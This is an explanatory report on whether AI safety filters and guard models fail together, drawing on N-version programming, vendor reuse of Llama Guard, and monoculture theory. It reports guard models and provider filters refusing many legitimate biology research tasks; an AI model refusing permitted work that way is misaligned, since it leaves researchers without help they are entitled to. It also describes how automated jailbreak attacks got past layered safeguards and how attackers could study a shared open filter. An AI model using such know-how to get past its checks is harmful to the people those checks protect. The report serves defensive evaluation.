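Eckhardt and Lee's model treats all teams as drawing from the same collection of programs. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, asked what happens if the teams use deliberately different methods, such as different programming languages or testing procedures. An input that is hard under method A may then be easy under method B. Each method has its own difficulty function, and a covariance takes the place of the variance:

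$$P(\text{both fail}) = p_A\,p_B + \mathrm{Cov}(\theta_A, \theta_B)$$

Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative. This happens if the two versions from the previous example still each fail half the time on a tenth of the inputs and 1% of the time on the rest, but their hard tenths do not overlap.

| Inputs that are hard for the two versions | Both fail |
|---|---|
| The same tenth | 2.5% |
| Unrelated (independent failures) | 0.35% |
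| Two separate tenths | 0.11% |

Each version is just as reliable as before, but the two now fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Miller showed that this is theoretically possible, but it is hard to know in advance which methods have different weaknesses.

Aircraft makers disagreed about whether to diversify their software. Airbus required different methods for the flight control software of its A320. According to Littlewood and colleagues, Boeing decided against separate software versions for the 777 because keeping teams apart would have restricted the conversations between software and system engineers that catch mistakes in the requirements. Separate versions do not protect against those mistakes, since every team would correctly implement the same wrong requirements.

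*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) applies the covariance formula to AI systems that write code and AI systems that check it. Ghanem argues that a different vendor is weak evidence of independence, because two vendors' models may have learned from much of the same public data. A conventional code analyser or a mathematical proof works differently and may catch what both models miss, though only for the kinds of bug it covers. By the same reasoning, adding a fixed rule that stops an agent from sending files outside the company could improve on a single guard model more than adding a second guard model would. Ghanem presents the broader claim, that related models fail together when they build, defend and test software, as a hypothesis that nobody has yet measured directly.

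### AI-written versions in 2026

N-version programming stayed rare partly because it meant paying several teams to do the same job. AI makes extra versions cheap, and in 2026 two groups checked whether such versions fail independently.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with the original specification. Combinations of five coding agents, 23 models and three programming languages produced 69 attempts, of which 48 passed the 200 entry tests. On a million random inputs, 27 of those 48 versions never failed. Two or more versions failed on the same input 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if versions failed independently.

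Most of the faulty programs got the same two launch conditions wrong, both of which involve finding the smallest circle that contains three points. Many calculated the circle that passes through all three points instead, which can be larger. Changing the language or the agent didn't reliably prevent shared failures. Of the 146 pairs of faulty versions written in different languages, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs.

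Ron and his colleagues then tried every possible group of three, and average failures fell from 387 per million inputs for one version to 131 for a majority vote. They call this the strongest evidence so far that the technique is useful with coding agents. The size of the drop calls for some caution because one bad program, with 10,469 failures, accounts for more than half of all the single-version failures. Without it, the single-version average would have been about 173. Voting is much better at cancelling out one bad program than at dealing with a mistake that many programs share.

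Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) ran a much broader study in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, with 224 programming-contest problems, twelve models, five languages and three prompt styles. They excluded problems that were too easy or too hard to reveal differences, and programs that failed basic tests. On ordinary inputs, about 66% of program pairs failed together significantly more often than chance would predict. On edge cases, such as the largest inputs allowed, the figure was 72%. Their baseline treats all the tests within each group as equally hard, so some of the excess is presumably Eckhardt and Lee's effect.

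A program counted as reliable if it passed every test for its problem. Average reliability was 0.88 for one program, 0.90 for a vote among three and 0.91 for a vote among five. Voting among three programs achieved 43% of the improvement that independent failures would have given, and voting among five achieved 44%. When all the programs came from the same model, these shares dropped to 27% and 24%. Mixing languages helped a little, and varying the prompt hardly mattered.

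The programs could also look more diverse than they were. On one problem, 34 faulty programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most contained the same basic mistake.

None of the twelve models was among the largest frontier systems, and the failures of newer models may overlap either more or less. Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models' failures overlapped less with those of other models, but Ghanem cites earlier work in which models' mistakes became more alike as their capabilities grew.

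### When a partial gain is worth having

A second filter can still be worth adding if it provides only half the benefit of an independent one. In the earlier example with ρ = 0.5, it reduces the share of harmful requests missed from 10% to 5.5%. A service that receives 10,000 harmful requests a month would let through 450 fewer. Whether this justifies the delay, the extra false refusals and the additional software to secure depends on how much damage each request could do.

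Using two filters should also be compared with using one better filter. In the contest problems, the best pairing of models reached a reliability of 0.97, but the strongest model reached 0.98 alone. An operator who already knows which filter is best, and can afford it, may gain little by adding a weaker one. But improving a single program gets harder as its obvious faults disappear. Littlewood and colleagues describe an experiment at commercial standards in which a second version masked about 70% of the first one's failures, and they suggest that improving one version by the same amount might have cost more.

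They also describe diversity as insurance against a single version turning out unusually bad. In the coding-agent experiment, for example, the program that failed 10,469 times had passed all 200 of its entry tests. No group of three failed more than 419 times, including the groups that contained that program.

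## Llama Guard inside many services

A second filter is a useful backup only if it differs from the first, and product names don't always show whether it does. Cloudflare and Snowflake, which stores and analyses business data, both sell AI filters under their own brands, but both have used Meta's Llama Guard to run them.

### Three products and a benchmark

When Cloudflare launched its gateway's guardrails in 2025, Liao wrote that the company planned to add other models. In August 2026, Cloudflare's documentation still listed Llama Guard 3 8B as the model that checks for all 13 categories of harmful content. Cloudflare has added a separate check for prompt injection, in which an attacker puts instructions into text that an AI model will read. But this check uses Prompt Guard 2, another Meta model.

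Customers who use Llama Guard 3 share its limits as well as its categories. Cloudflare lists eight supported languages, which don't include Chinese, Japanese or Arabic.

Cloudflare put the same model into a second product, Firewall for AI, which inspects prompts on their way to a customer's website or app. In *Block unsafe prompts targeting your LLM endpoints with Firewall for AI*, Radwan and Deschamps warned that the model's knowledge stops at a fixed date, so it may miss recent context when it judges text about defamation or elections. A new false rumour about a politician could therefore get past the filter at every customer that uses it.

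They wrote this while the product was in beta, and it may no longer describe what customers get. The product is now called AI Security for Apps, and Cloudflare's *AI Security for Apps is now generally available* (2026), published in March, doesn't name the model that detects harmful topics. Cloudflare also announced that IBM would offer the product to its own cloud customers. IBM makes its own guard model, Granite Guardian, but if Cloudflare's product still uses Llama Guard, some customers who buy it through IBM will be using Meta's filter, run by Cloudflare.

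When Snowflake released its filter, Cortex Guard, in July 2024, it said the filter used Llama Guard 2 (Snowflake, 2024). Snowflake's later documentation lists Llama Guard 3 instead. That documentation dates from late 2025 at the earliest, because it also lists Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

A shared filter can spread improvements as well as flaws. In Llama Guard 3, Meta added defamation, elections and the abuse of code-running tools to the 11 categories in version 2. But customers get an improvement only when their supplier installs it. Meta has since released Llama Guard 4, which Artificial Analysis included in its comparison, but the documentation from Cloudflare and Snowflake still names version 3.

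A company might put Cloudflare's firewall in front of an app that runs on Snowflake and uses Snowflake's filter, Cortex Guard. If Cloudflare hasn't changed the model since the beta, both vendors' filters are Llama Guard 3. They wouldn't make exactly the same mistakes, because the firewall checks the user's prompt and Cortex Guard checks the model's response. But an attacker could prepare for both by studying one downloaded model.

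Liao's post also pointed out that MLCommons, an industry consortium that publishes AI benchmarks, used Llama Guard to evaluate other models. It did so in its first safety benchmark, described in *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (2024), where Llama Guard alone judged 560,170 responses from 13 models. People checked 1,320 of those responses, half of which Llama Guard had flagged, and agreed with it on 70.4%. Nearly half of the flags they checked were false alarms. MLCommons warned readers not to treat the grades as a meaningful measure of safety.

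Using the same filter to block answers and to grade them also hides the harmful answers it misses. If a service blocks every answer that Llama Guard labels unsafe, and the same version of Llama Guard then grades the remaining answers, the service will get a perfect score even if some of those answers are harmful.

According to *AILuminate* (2025), MLCommons replaced the single judge with several models in version 1.0 and kept their identities secret, so that nobody could get a perfect score by using the same combination as a guard. The candidates included Llama Guard, WildGuard and ShieldGemma, as well as general-purpose models from Meta and Mistral. Outsiders can't tell whether Llama Guard is still one of the judges.

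### Why downloads don't measure use

These documents show that several products have used the same filter, but not how many services depend on it. Download counts from Hugging Face, the main public site for open-weight models, don't measure that either.

Cloudflare could download Llama Guard once and run it for every gateway customer, so all of those services might count as a single download. An automated test that fetches a fresh copy every night adds 365 downloads a year without protecting any service. Some operators get the model elsewhere. Microsoft's Azure cloud, for example, lists Meta's *Llama Guard 3 8B* in its own catalogue.

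Download counts also don't include filters that nobody can download. Artificial Analysis notes that OpenAI offers its omni-moderation model only as a hosted service. OpenAI can count the requests that model handles, but Mistral AI can't count requests to Shieldstral, the guard model it released in 2026. According to Mistral AI's *Policy-based content moderation with Shieldstral*, the company doesn't host the model, so operators have to run their own copies.

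The number of requests that each filter checks would be a much better measure. Cloudflare says its network carries traffic from about 20% of the web, but in its posts about the two products it doesn't say what share of those sites have turned on Llama Guard. Geer and his co-authors could cite estimates that Windows had more than 90% of its market. The evidence for Llama Guard supports a much weaker claim, that large suppliers reuse it.

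### Where the guard models come from

Operators who want to avoid Llama Guard have many alternatives. The table compares guard models from eight organisations, based on the makers' descriptions, *ReasoningShield* (2025) and the comparison by Artificial Analysis.

| Guard model | Maker | Base model | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | Meta | Llama 3.1 | 14 categories |
| Nemotron Safety Guard v3 | NVIDIA | Llama 3.1 | 23 categories |
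| WildGuard | Allen Institute for AI | Mistral 7B | 13 categories |
| Shieldstral | Mistral AI | Ministral 3 | Written by the operator |
| ShieldGemma | Google | Gemma 2 | Four categories, or the operator's own guideline |
| Granite Guardian 4.1 | IBM | Granite | Written by the operator |
| Qwen3Guard | Alibaba | Qwen3 | Categories and three risk levels |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | OpenAI | gpt-oss | Written by the operator |

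The eight guards come from six families of base models, with two built on Llama and two on Mistral models. The Llama pair is more closely related, because both start from Llama 3.1, whereas WildGuard and Shieldstral start from different Mistral models. Two older guards listed in *ReasoningShield* also belong to these families. MD-Judge is built on Mistral 7B, and Beaver-Dam-7B is built on the original Llama.

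Training data is harder to trace. Meta, Google and IBM all used the same Anthropic prompts, but developers have also used text written by AI models. For part of Llama Guard 3's data, Meta had Llama 3 write answers based on search results. It also had language models write safe and unsafe requests to a code-running tool, and used another model without safety training to carry out the unsafe ones. The Allen Institute's WildGuardMix dataset is mostly synthetic, according to *AILuminate*. If a model rarely produces some kind of harmful text, a guard trained on its output may have few examples of it to learn from.

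Developers also reuse each other's labelled datasets, such as Aegis 2.0. In *Shieldstral*, Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues (2026) combined many datasets whose labels and categories didn't match by turning the examples into yes-or-no questions about whether a text violates a given policy. Mixing sources should make Shieldstral less dependent on any one group of annotators, but it can't supply examples of a harm that all the sources left out.

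Some guards share policy categories with the benchmarks that test them. Llama Guard 3 follows MLCommons' list of hazards, and Cloudflare's customers choose from 13 of its categories. Bias isn't one of them, and *AILuminate* acknowledges that its benchmark doesn't test for bias either. A service could block everything on Cloudflare's list and do well on the benchmark, yet still give biased answers.

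Guards that accept a policy from the operator avoid this problem, at least in principle. According to Mistral AI's *Shieldstral 1.0*, the operator writes the rule in ordinary language and gets back a score. Two banks could then enforce different rules. But both would still use the same weights, so wording that causes an error at one bank might well cause an error at the other. And if both banks copy their policy from the same example in the documentation, they share the categories again.

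### When a better tool makes the group worse

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) showed in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that sharing an algorithm can do harm even without attacks or unusual failures. They studied companies that use the same algorithm to rank job applicants, and found that the companies can make worse decisions as a group after they all adopt a more accurate tool.

In a simplified version of their model, two firms each hire one person from the same three applicants, one excellent and two ordinary. A coin toss decides which firm chooses first, and each firm takes the highest applicant on its ranking who is still available. A firm's own staff rank the excellent applicant first half the time and last the other half. A commercial algorithm ranks that applicant first 70% of the time and last otherwise, but it gives every customer the same ranking.

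| Rankings used | Firm 1 hires the excellent applicant | Firm 2 hires the excellent applicant | Either firm does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both firms use their own staff | 37.5% | 37.5% | 75% |
| Firm 1 uses the algorithm, Firm 2 its staff | 52.5% | 32.5% | 85% |
| Both firms use the algorithm | 35% | 35% | 70% |

Switching to the algorithm raises Firm 1's chance from 37.5% to 52.5%. Firm 2 then gains by switching too, since its chance rises from 32.5% to 35%. Each choice is sensible, but both firms end up worse off than when they used their own staff. When the algorithm overlooks the excellent applicant, neither firm hires that person, whereas with separate staff the second firm might have noticed the applicant the first one missed.

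The two firms do best as a group when they use different methods, but neither wants to be the one that keeps its less accurate staff. Buyers of Windows faced a similar choice.

In this example, the trap exists only if the algorithm is right between about 67% and 75% of the time. Below that range, the second firm does better by keeping its own staff, and above it, both firms are better off sharing the algorithm.

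Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that if two conditions hold, then however accurate the staff are, some more accurate algorithm creates this trap. First, when two independent, equally accurate rankings disagree on the best applicant, each ranking's first choice must still be better on average than its second. Second, the firm that chooses later must do better when the earlier firm used a less accurate ranking, because the earlier firm is then more likely to leave a good applicant behind.

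These conditions don't always hold. In one standard model of ranking errors, sharing an algorithm makes no difference beyond its accuracy. In another case, with 15 applicants, the second firm did better by using the same ranking as its competitor. The losses can also be small. In one calculation, the average quality of hires fell by about 4%, and in another, with three firms, each firm's result fell from 0.552 to 0.551.

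The result doesn't apply directly to AI services, because they don't compete to catch harmful requests. But the arithmetic matters when one request passes through filters that two companies chose separately, such as an app developer and the gateway it rents. Suppose the best available filter catches 70% of attacks and a private one catches 50%. Two identical copies of the best filter still catch only 70%. If failures were independent, two different private filters would together catch 75%, and one of each would catch 85%. If both companies pick the filter with the highest benchmark score, they could end up with identical copies.

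Kleinberg and Raghavan also mention a concern that individual applicants may be shut out everywhere if every employer uses the same algorithm. A shared filter could have a similar effect on people whose requests it wrongly refuses. A nurse whose legitimate question about overdoses triggers the filter could switch to another service that uses it and get blocked again.

### Evidence against a monoculture

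Suppliers have begun to make their filters easier to replace. Databricks, a data company that competes with Snowflake, lets customers choose the language model that applies a guardrail's policy. Lortz's *How to safeguard AI workloads with Unity Gateway Guardrails* describes an imaginary coffee company that wants to stop its AI assistant from naming competitors. OpenAI's GPT-5 nano, which Lortz gives as an example of a default, and GPT-5 mini don't enforce the rule reliably, so the company switches to GPT-5.4 mini, which does.

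This is good evidence against lock-in, since Microsoft's customers in 2003 couldn't change operating systems nearly so easily. But customers who never change the default will still share a model. Databricks also wrote the instructions for its built-in guardrails in advance, so a customer who changes only the model still shares those instructions with other customers.

The choice of guard models has also grown. Artificial Analysis compared 13 from seven organisations, not including Shieldstral. Libraries such as any-guardrail make it easier to switch between guards. An operator can therefore leave Llama Guard without building a replacement, though this doesn't guarantee that customers are spread evenly among the available models.

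Large AI companies also run private classifiers. Attackers can't download OpenAI's omni-moderation and study it on their own machines, as they can with Llama Guard. They can send it test inputs, but OpenAI may notice and respond. Keeping a classifier private makes its mistakes harder to find, but if many outside developers rely on it, their services still share those mistakes.

Services that use the same filter usually have different AI models behind it. *AILuminate* describes a preliminary study by the company PRISM Eval, which tried several jailbreaking techniques on three AI systems. Techniques that worked on one system were often less effective on the others. An attacker who gets a request past a shared filter may still have to overcome a different model's refusals at each service. The study was small and didn't test guard models, so it can't show how much protection these differences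 between models provide.

The evidence suggests that the market is varied, with a few large suppliers reusing the same components, and that no single filter protects nearly everyone. Switching to a different component may not be enough if its developers made the same design choice. SC Media's *Shell injection flaw found in 10 of 11 open-source AI agents* (2026) gives an example in GuardFall, a weakness that the security company Adversa AI traced to a common way of filtering agents' commands.

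## Six open guard models given the same biology requests

In August 2026, LatchBio gave the same 73 biology requests to six open-weight guard models from six makers. If guards from different makers get the same requests wrong, an operator can't escape the problem by switching suppliers. LatchBio sells biosecurity audits and red-teaming to AI developers (*Latch Biosecurity*), so it benefits when existing safeguards look weak. It ran the test a few days after the release of Shieldstral, which Mistral's *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026) describes as outperforming models up to seven times its size.

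### Detection and false refusals

Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues (2026), several of whom work at LatchBio, wrote the requests in *BioSecBench-Refusal* to test AI agents. LatchBio tested the guard models on 40 legitimate tasks adapted from published research and 33 red-team tasks that each conceal a biosecurity hazard. Agents can examine a task with software tools, but these guards only read text, so LatchBio put the data files into the request. Each guard judged every task three times, and LatchBio counted the majority verdict. Shieldstral and gpt-oss-safeguard accept a policy from the operator, so LatchBio gave them one about biosecurity. The other four applied their own categories.

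The table shows results for five of the guards, from LatchBio's *Open Source Classifiers Do Not Stop AI Bioweapon Generation*. WildGuard's detection figure is calculated from its overall score.

| Guard model | Threats caught, of 33 | Legitimate tasks refused, of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 25 (76%) | 22 (55%) |
| WildGuard | about 11 (33%) | 11 (27.5%) |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 8 (24%) | 11 (27.5%) |
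| Shieldstral, at its strictest threshold | 8 (24%) | more than half |
| Nemotron | 3 (9%) | 5 (12.5%) |

The sixth guard, Qwen3Guard, refused 14 legitimate tasks (35%).

A filter that approved everything would have been right on 40 of the 73 tasks. Llama Guard 4 did best, with 43. Its detection rate was 21 points higher than its false-refusal rate, but with so few tasks the margin of error is also about 21 points, so even this result could be due to chance. The other guards in the table were about as likely to refuse a legitimate task as a threat, except Shieldstral, which was more likely to refuse a legitimate task. LatchBio also reports an overall accuracy of roughly 28% for Nemotron, which contradicts the 52% calculated from the table.

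Changing Shieldstral's threshold didn't help. The model gave the threats an average score of 0.005 and the legitimate tasks 0.072. When one threat and one legitimate task were picked at random, it scored the legitimate one as more dangerous about 59% of the time. LatchBio calls this ordering backwards, but with 73 tasks, the result isn't clearly different from guessing.

Llama Guard 4 reached some correct verdicts for odd reasons. It cited its weapons of mass destruction category 34 times on legitimate research and only three times on actual threats. It flagged most of the threats it caught under "Code Interpreter Abuse", apparently because they contained scripts or data files, so it may miss threats that don't contain them.

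### Tasks that five guards refused

Four of the legitimate tasks were each refused by five of the six guards: a set of tools for engineering *Salmonella*, a gene drive to control malaria, a mouse model of multiple sclerosis and a study of a virus that causes meningitis. Four guards also refused an Ebola diagnostic test.

If the guards had decided independently, at the rates above, at most about one legitimate task would have drawn five or more refusals. LatchBio doesn't state which threshold it used for Shieldstral in this count, but the result holds for any threshold. So the guards tended to refuse the same tasks. Strictness alone doesn't explain the pattern of refusals, since Llama Guard 4 refused more than half of the legitimate tasks but was the only guard to approve the *Salmonella* one.

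LatchBio suspects that the guards react to the names of diseases and technologies that often appear in alarming text, but the guards gave very different reasons. Qwen3Guard labelled the malaria task "Sexual Content", while Llama Guard 4 classified it as a weapons request. The written reasoning from gpt-oss-safeguard acknowledged that the work was defensive but concluded that the design was specific enough to break the policy anyway. Knight and Leveson saw something similar in 1986, when programs failed together because of faults that looked unrelated.

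gpt-oss-safeguard tended to write longer reasoning when it judged threats correctly and when it judged legitimate tasks incorrectly. For threats, the median was 343 words for correct verdicts and 141 for wrong ones. For legitimate tasks, it was 202 words for correct verdicts and 321 for wrong ones.

On some long stretches of biological data, WildGuard got stuck repeating itself instead of giving a verdict. LatchBio did not see this failure in any of the other guards.

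The shared refusals also may not all have been errors. Wintermute and colleagues chose routine tasks that often contain worrying language, and they say that even an ideal agent might refuse some of them. Five guards that refuse the same task may be applying a stricter standard than LatchBio's.

The missed threats are even harder to interpret. Nemotron missed 30 of the 33 and gpt-oss-safeguard missed 25, so they must have missed at least 22 of the same threats. If they failed independently, they would share about 23 misses, and they could share at most 25. With this many misses, a test this small can't show whether the guards have the same weaknesses. LatchBio didn't publish error correlations for pairs of guards, and outsiders can't easily calculate them because access to most of the tasks is restricted.

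Biology may also have been an unfair test for some of the guards. According to LatchBio, only Llama Guard 4 explicitly mentions biological weapons in its categories. Two guards that were not trained on biology will both do badly at it, but they might still make quite different mistakes on fraud or harassment. The tasks were also fixed in advance, whereas Alotaibi and Ahmed tested layered safeguards under deliberate attack.

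The large AI companies' private filters had similar trouble. Wintermute and colleagues ran 61 routine and 46 red-team tasks on 16 combinations of AI model and agent software, with models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. Refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on red-team tasks, and nearly every combination refused a larger share of the routine tasks. Most refusals came from the providers' filters. For example, OpenAI's filter blocked 40% of the routine tasks sent to GPT-5.5, and the model declined another 4%.

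Combinations that refused more routine tasks also refused more red-team tasks, with a correlation of 0.91. Wintermute and colleagues take this as a sign that the filters react to surface wording. The correlation could also mean that some filters are stricter than others overall.

Models vary in strictness. *RefusalBench* (2026) tested 19 leading models on a separate collection of biology prompts. On its leaderboard, nine models refused at least 95% of the clearly dangerous prompts, but the share of harmless prompts they refused ranged from 3% for Grok 4.20 to 91% for Kimi K2.6. Different refusal rates don't rule out shared errors, because a strict model may refuse everything a lenient one refuses and more.

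### Agreement among hundreds of language models

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used far more data, though on general-purpose models instead of guards. The study compared pairs of models on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong, using answers from two public leaderboards. On HELM, a Stanford leaderboard with 71 models and 14,042 questions, the two models picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, while random guessing among the wrong answers would give 33%. For 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, the figure was 42%, against 13% for guessing.

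Models agreed more when they came from the same company, shared a base architecture or were similar in size. On Hugging Face, a shared architecture raised agreement by about 8 percentage points and a shared company by about 7, with the other factors held constant. More accurate models also agreed more on their mistakes, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures.

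These factors explained only 34% of the variation between pairs on Hugging Face and 61% on HELM. A model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two.

Their measure doesn't carry over directly to guard models. A guard usually has only two possible verdicts, so when two guards are both wrong about a request, they give the same wrong answer. The relevant measure for guards is how often they are wrong on the same request.

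Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate 60 résumés against job descriptions, then simulated employers who each interview the top quarter of applicants. If 20 employers chose at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews. When each employer used a randomly chosen model, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable, in which case the models' shared low ratings were correct.

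Bommasani and colleagues studied this kind of exclusion in *Picking on the Same Person* (2022). They tested the component-sharing hypothesis, which holds that systems built from the same components tend to fail the same people. The results were mixed when the shared component was a foundation model, a large general model that developers adapt to many tasks. In both image and language tests, the way developers adapted the model significantly affected how similar the outcomes were. How much two guards built on the same base model differ could therefore depend on how their makers trained them afterwards.

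### How much agreement to expect

Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, objected that findings like these depend on how much agreement the researcher expects from independent models and on which models and questions the researcher includes. The criticism comes partly from inside the field, since Garg also worked on the study by Kim and colleagues and Raghavan co-developed the hiring model.

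Two hypothetical guards screen a set of harmful requests, some easy to recognise and some hard. Each guard misses 10% of the easy requests and 60% of the hard ones. Among requests of the same difficulty, their failures are independent.

| Test set | Each guard misses | Both miss | Both would miss, judging by overall rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| All easy | 10% | 1% | 1% |
| 80% easy, 20% hard | 20% | 8% | 4% |
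| Half easy, half hard | 35% | 18.5% | 12.25% |
| All hard | 60% | 36% | 36% |

On the second test set, one researcher multiplies the overall miss rates, expects the guards to fail together on 4% of requests, and reports that they do so twice as often as expected. Another allows for some requests being harder than others, as Eckhardt and Lee did, expects 8%, and reports no excess. Both calculations are correct and use the same data. The result also depends on which requests are tested, because the apparent excess disappears if the test contains only hard requests, even though the guards fail together most often on those.

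Jo and colleagues made the second researcher's adjustment to the two leaderboards. They used item response theory, a method from educational testing that gives each question its own difficulty:

$$P(\text{model } j \text{ gets question } i \text{ right}) = \Phi(a_i\theta_j + d_i)$$

Here θ is the model's ability, *d* is higher for easier questions, *a* measures how strongly the result depends on ability, and Φ turns the total into a probability. Letting *d* vary between questions sharply reduced most of the excess agreement, and for some pairs of models the excess went from strongly positive to slightly negative.

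That doesn't prove the models are independent, because the difficulty estimates come from the models' own answers. If every model has the same flaw, the questions it affects will look difficult, and the adjustment will hide the flaw. Jo and colleagues showed this with 57 small models that predicted whether people earned more than $50,000. Forty were random forests, which combine many decision trees. The forests showed excess agreement only when the researchers analysed them together with other kinds of model, for which different people were hard to classify.

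The same thing could happen with LatchBio's six guards. Someone analyzing only those guards might classify the malaria task as hard and see nothing unusual in five refusals. Adding expert reviewers, or a filter that works in a completely different way, could show whether the task is hard in general or only for guard models.

Jo and colleagues also proved that a flexible enough baseline can make any pattern of agreement look independent. They therefore want researchers to justify their baseline before looking at the results, then try several reasonable ones. On HELM, they couldn't tell whether the models were too alike. On Hugging Face, the models fell into clusters that matched their makers and model families better than their accuracy or strengths in particular subjects. Jo and colleagues took this as evidence of some real monoculture.

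For an operator running the two imaginary guards, 8% of the harmful requests in the second test set get through regardless of the baseline. The baseline matters more when the operator decides how to respond. If those requests are hard for every kind of filter, buying a guard from another maker won't help much, but if the guards share a gap in their training data, one trained on different data might help.

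### Training predictors that fail differently

A developer could also try to build guards whose mistakes don't overlap. Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, worked out when this is possible for predictors that choose between two answers. Their measure is the chance that all *k* predictors get a particular input wrong. If each predictor trains on its own independent data and has a chance *q* of failing on that input, the chance that all *k* fail is *q*ᵏ.

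Collecting separate data for every predictor is expensive, so Cohen and colleagues asked how much developers can achieve with a single dataset. The answer depends on why a predictor fails. Suppose that one kind of request makes up a thousandth of all requests. A random training set of 1,000 examples has a 37% chance of containing none of them, and every predictor trained on that set may then fail on them. With 5,000 examples, the chance falls to 0.7%. Cohen and colleagues proved that in the worst case developers cannot avoid needing more data. Reducing the chance of joint failure on an input to γ may require multiplying the amount of data by a factor proportional to log(1/γ).

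Other failures come from random choices during training, such as the order of the examples. Training again on the same data can help with these if the method is "pointwise replicable". This means that, if the random choices stay the same, two independent training sets lead to the same answer on any given input with probability at least 1 − ρ. For an input with *q* below one half, Cohen and colleagues proved that

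$$P(\text{all } k \text{ fail}) \le (2q + \sqrt{\rho})^k$$

for at least a fraction 1 − √ρ of possible training sets. If *q* is 5% and ρ is 1%, the chance that three predictors all fail is at most 0.8%, for at least 90% of training sets.

A method that gives stable answers on different data can still produce varied predictors, because stability ensures that, on most datasets, failures depend mainly on the method's random choices, and fresh choices can then avoid them. But making a method this stable takes a lot of data, roughly in proportion to 1/ρ² or more. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that, unless developers need the stability for another reason, it usually takes less data to give each predictor its own share.

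Splitting a fixed amount of data between two predictors can help too, although each then learns from less. If each trains on a separate half, the worst-case bound on joint failure is proportional to *d*/*n*, where *n* is the number of examples and *d* measures how complicated the possible rules are. If a developer trains one predictor on all the data and uses it twice, the bound is larger by a factor of about log(*n*/*d*). This result assumes that one of the possible rules is always right. There may be no such rule for requests like LatchBio's, where experts may disagree about what to refuse. Cohen and colleagues also note that errors in shared labels can cause predictors to fail together.

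Training guards on separate data also doesn't make their misses independent if they start from the same base model. Suppose half of the available base models lead to guards that miss a certain request 10% of the time, and the other half lead to guards that miss it 50% of the time. Two guards with independently chosen base models both miss the request 9% of the time. If they share one randomly chosen base model, both miss it 13% of the time, even if everything else about their training is independent. Repeating only the later training generally can't fix a blind spot that comes from the base model.

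## A stack of seven safeguards, measured in 2026

Guards with different training data and base models may still fail together if they protect the same AI model, because some harmful answers are easier to get out of that model than others. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested this in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* by building a stack of seven safeguards around one model and attacking it. The automated attacks reworded each request until a version worked or they ran out of tries. The study is a revision of *Layered LLM Defenses as an Ensemble* (Alotaibi, Jabbar and colleagues, 2026), which reached some different conclusions.

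The protected model was Vicuna-7B, a small open-weight chat model from 2023 with weak safety training. The stack around it contained:

- a likelihood filter, which blocks prompts containing text that a language model finds very improbable
- a token-anomaly filter, which looks for odd-looking text with a simple statistic instead of a neural network
- two probes, small classifiers that read the protected model's internal activity, one at an early layer of the network and one in the middle
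- a guard model, which in the first version of the study was Llama Guard 3 8B, the filter that Cloudflare runs for its customers
- a refusal-priming prompt, extra text that makes the protected model more inclined to refuse
- a perturbation aggregator, which has the model answer several slightly altered copies of the prompt, sorts the answers into refusals and non-refusals, and returns one from the larger group.

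### What each layer stopped

Alotaibi and Ahmed used 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public test set, to run two independent types of attack against each layer, three times each. An attempt succeeded if the prompt got past the safeguard and an automated grader judged the model's answer harmful. They also sent each layer 100 harmless prompts on similar subjects.

| Protection | First attack succeeded | Second attack succeeded | Harmless prompts refused |
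|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 22% | 8% |
| Likelihood filter | 72% | 24% | 8% |
| Token-anomaly filter | 74% | 24% | 8% |
| Early-layer probe | 75% | 21% | 15% |
| Middle-layer probe | 73% | 21% | 26% |
| Refusal-priming prompt | 75% | 7% | 39% |
| Perturbation aggregator | 65% | 19% | 20% |
| Guard model | 3% | 19% | 26% |

The guard model provided nearly all the protection against the first attack. The aggregator helped a little, and the other five layers made no measurable difference. Some figures are slightly higher than for the unprotected model because the searches against a safeguard started from prompts produced by the unprotected runs, so those searches had longer to succeed.

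The middle-layer probe blocked 89% of the harmful requests in their original wording, but none of the prompts that the first attack produced. A test without an adaptive attacker would not have revealed this weakness.

The first attack got past the guard model in 3% of attempts, and the second did in 19%. Extra effort can't explain the difference, since the second attack tried a median of 24 candidate prompts per request and the first tried 720. The guard may have contributed very little against the second attack. Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that it still held in 81% of attempts, but the attack failed in 78% with no safeguard at all. The refusal-priming prompt was useless against the first attack but cut the second's success rate from 22% to 7%. An operator who tested with only one of the two attacks would be misled about which layer to keep.

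Alotaibi and Ahmed tested a fixed set of prompts with Vicuna, then swapped it for Llama 2, an older Meta model with much stronger safety training. The three safeguards that read only the prompt blocked exactly the same share both times, because their decisions don't depend on the model they protect. A prompt that passes a shared filter at one service should therefore pass it at any other service with the same settings.

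### Three kinds of overlap

People who say that two safeguards "fail together" can mean several things, and Alotaibi and Ahmed measured three of them separately.

Request overlap compares which harmful requests get past each layer when an attacker targets each one separately. Suppose a request gets past the likelihood filter in one wording and past the guard model in another. Both layers are vulnerable to that request, but there may be no single wording that gets past both.

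Prompt overlap compares what happens when both layers receive exactly the same text, as they do in a deployed stack. The joint-failure formula from the N-version debate applies to this kind of overlap.

Whole-stack success is the share of requests that get through when the attacker targets all seven layers at once. It can differ from any figure calculated from the layers' separate results, because the attacker can search for a wording that gets past the whole combination, and some layers change what the next one receives.

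### The control

Request overlap might be high simply because some requests are easy to get through any safeguard. To measure this effect, Alotaibi and Ahmed ran the first attack three times against the unprotected model, with different random choices each time, and compared the lists of successful requests.
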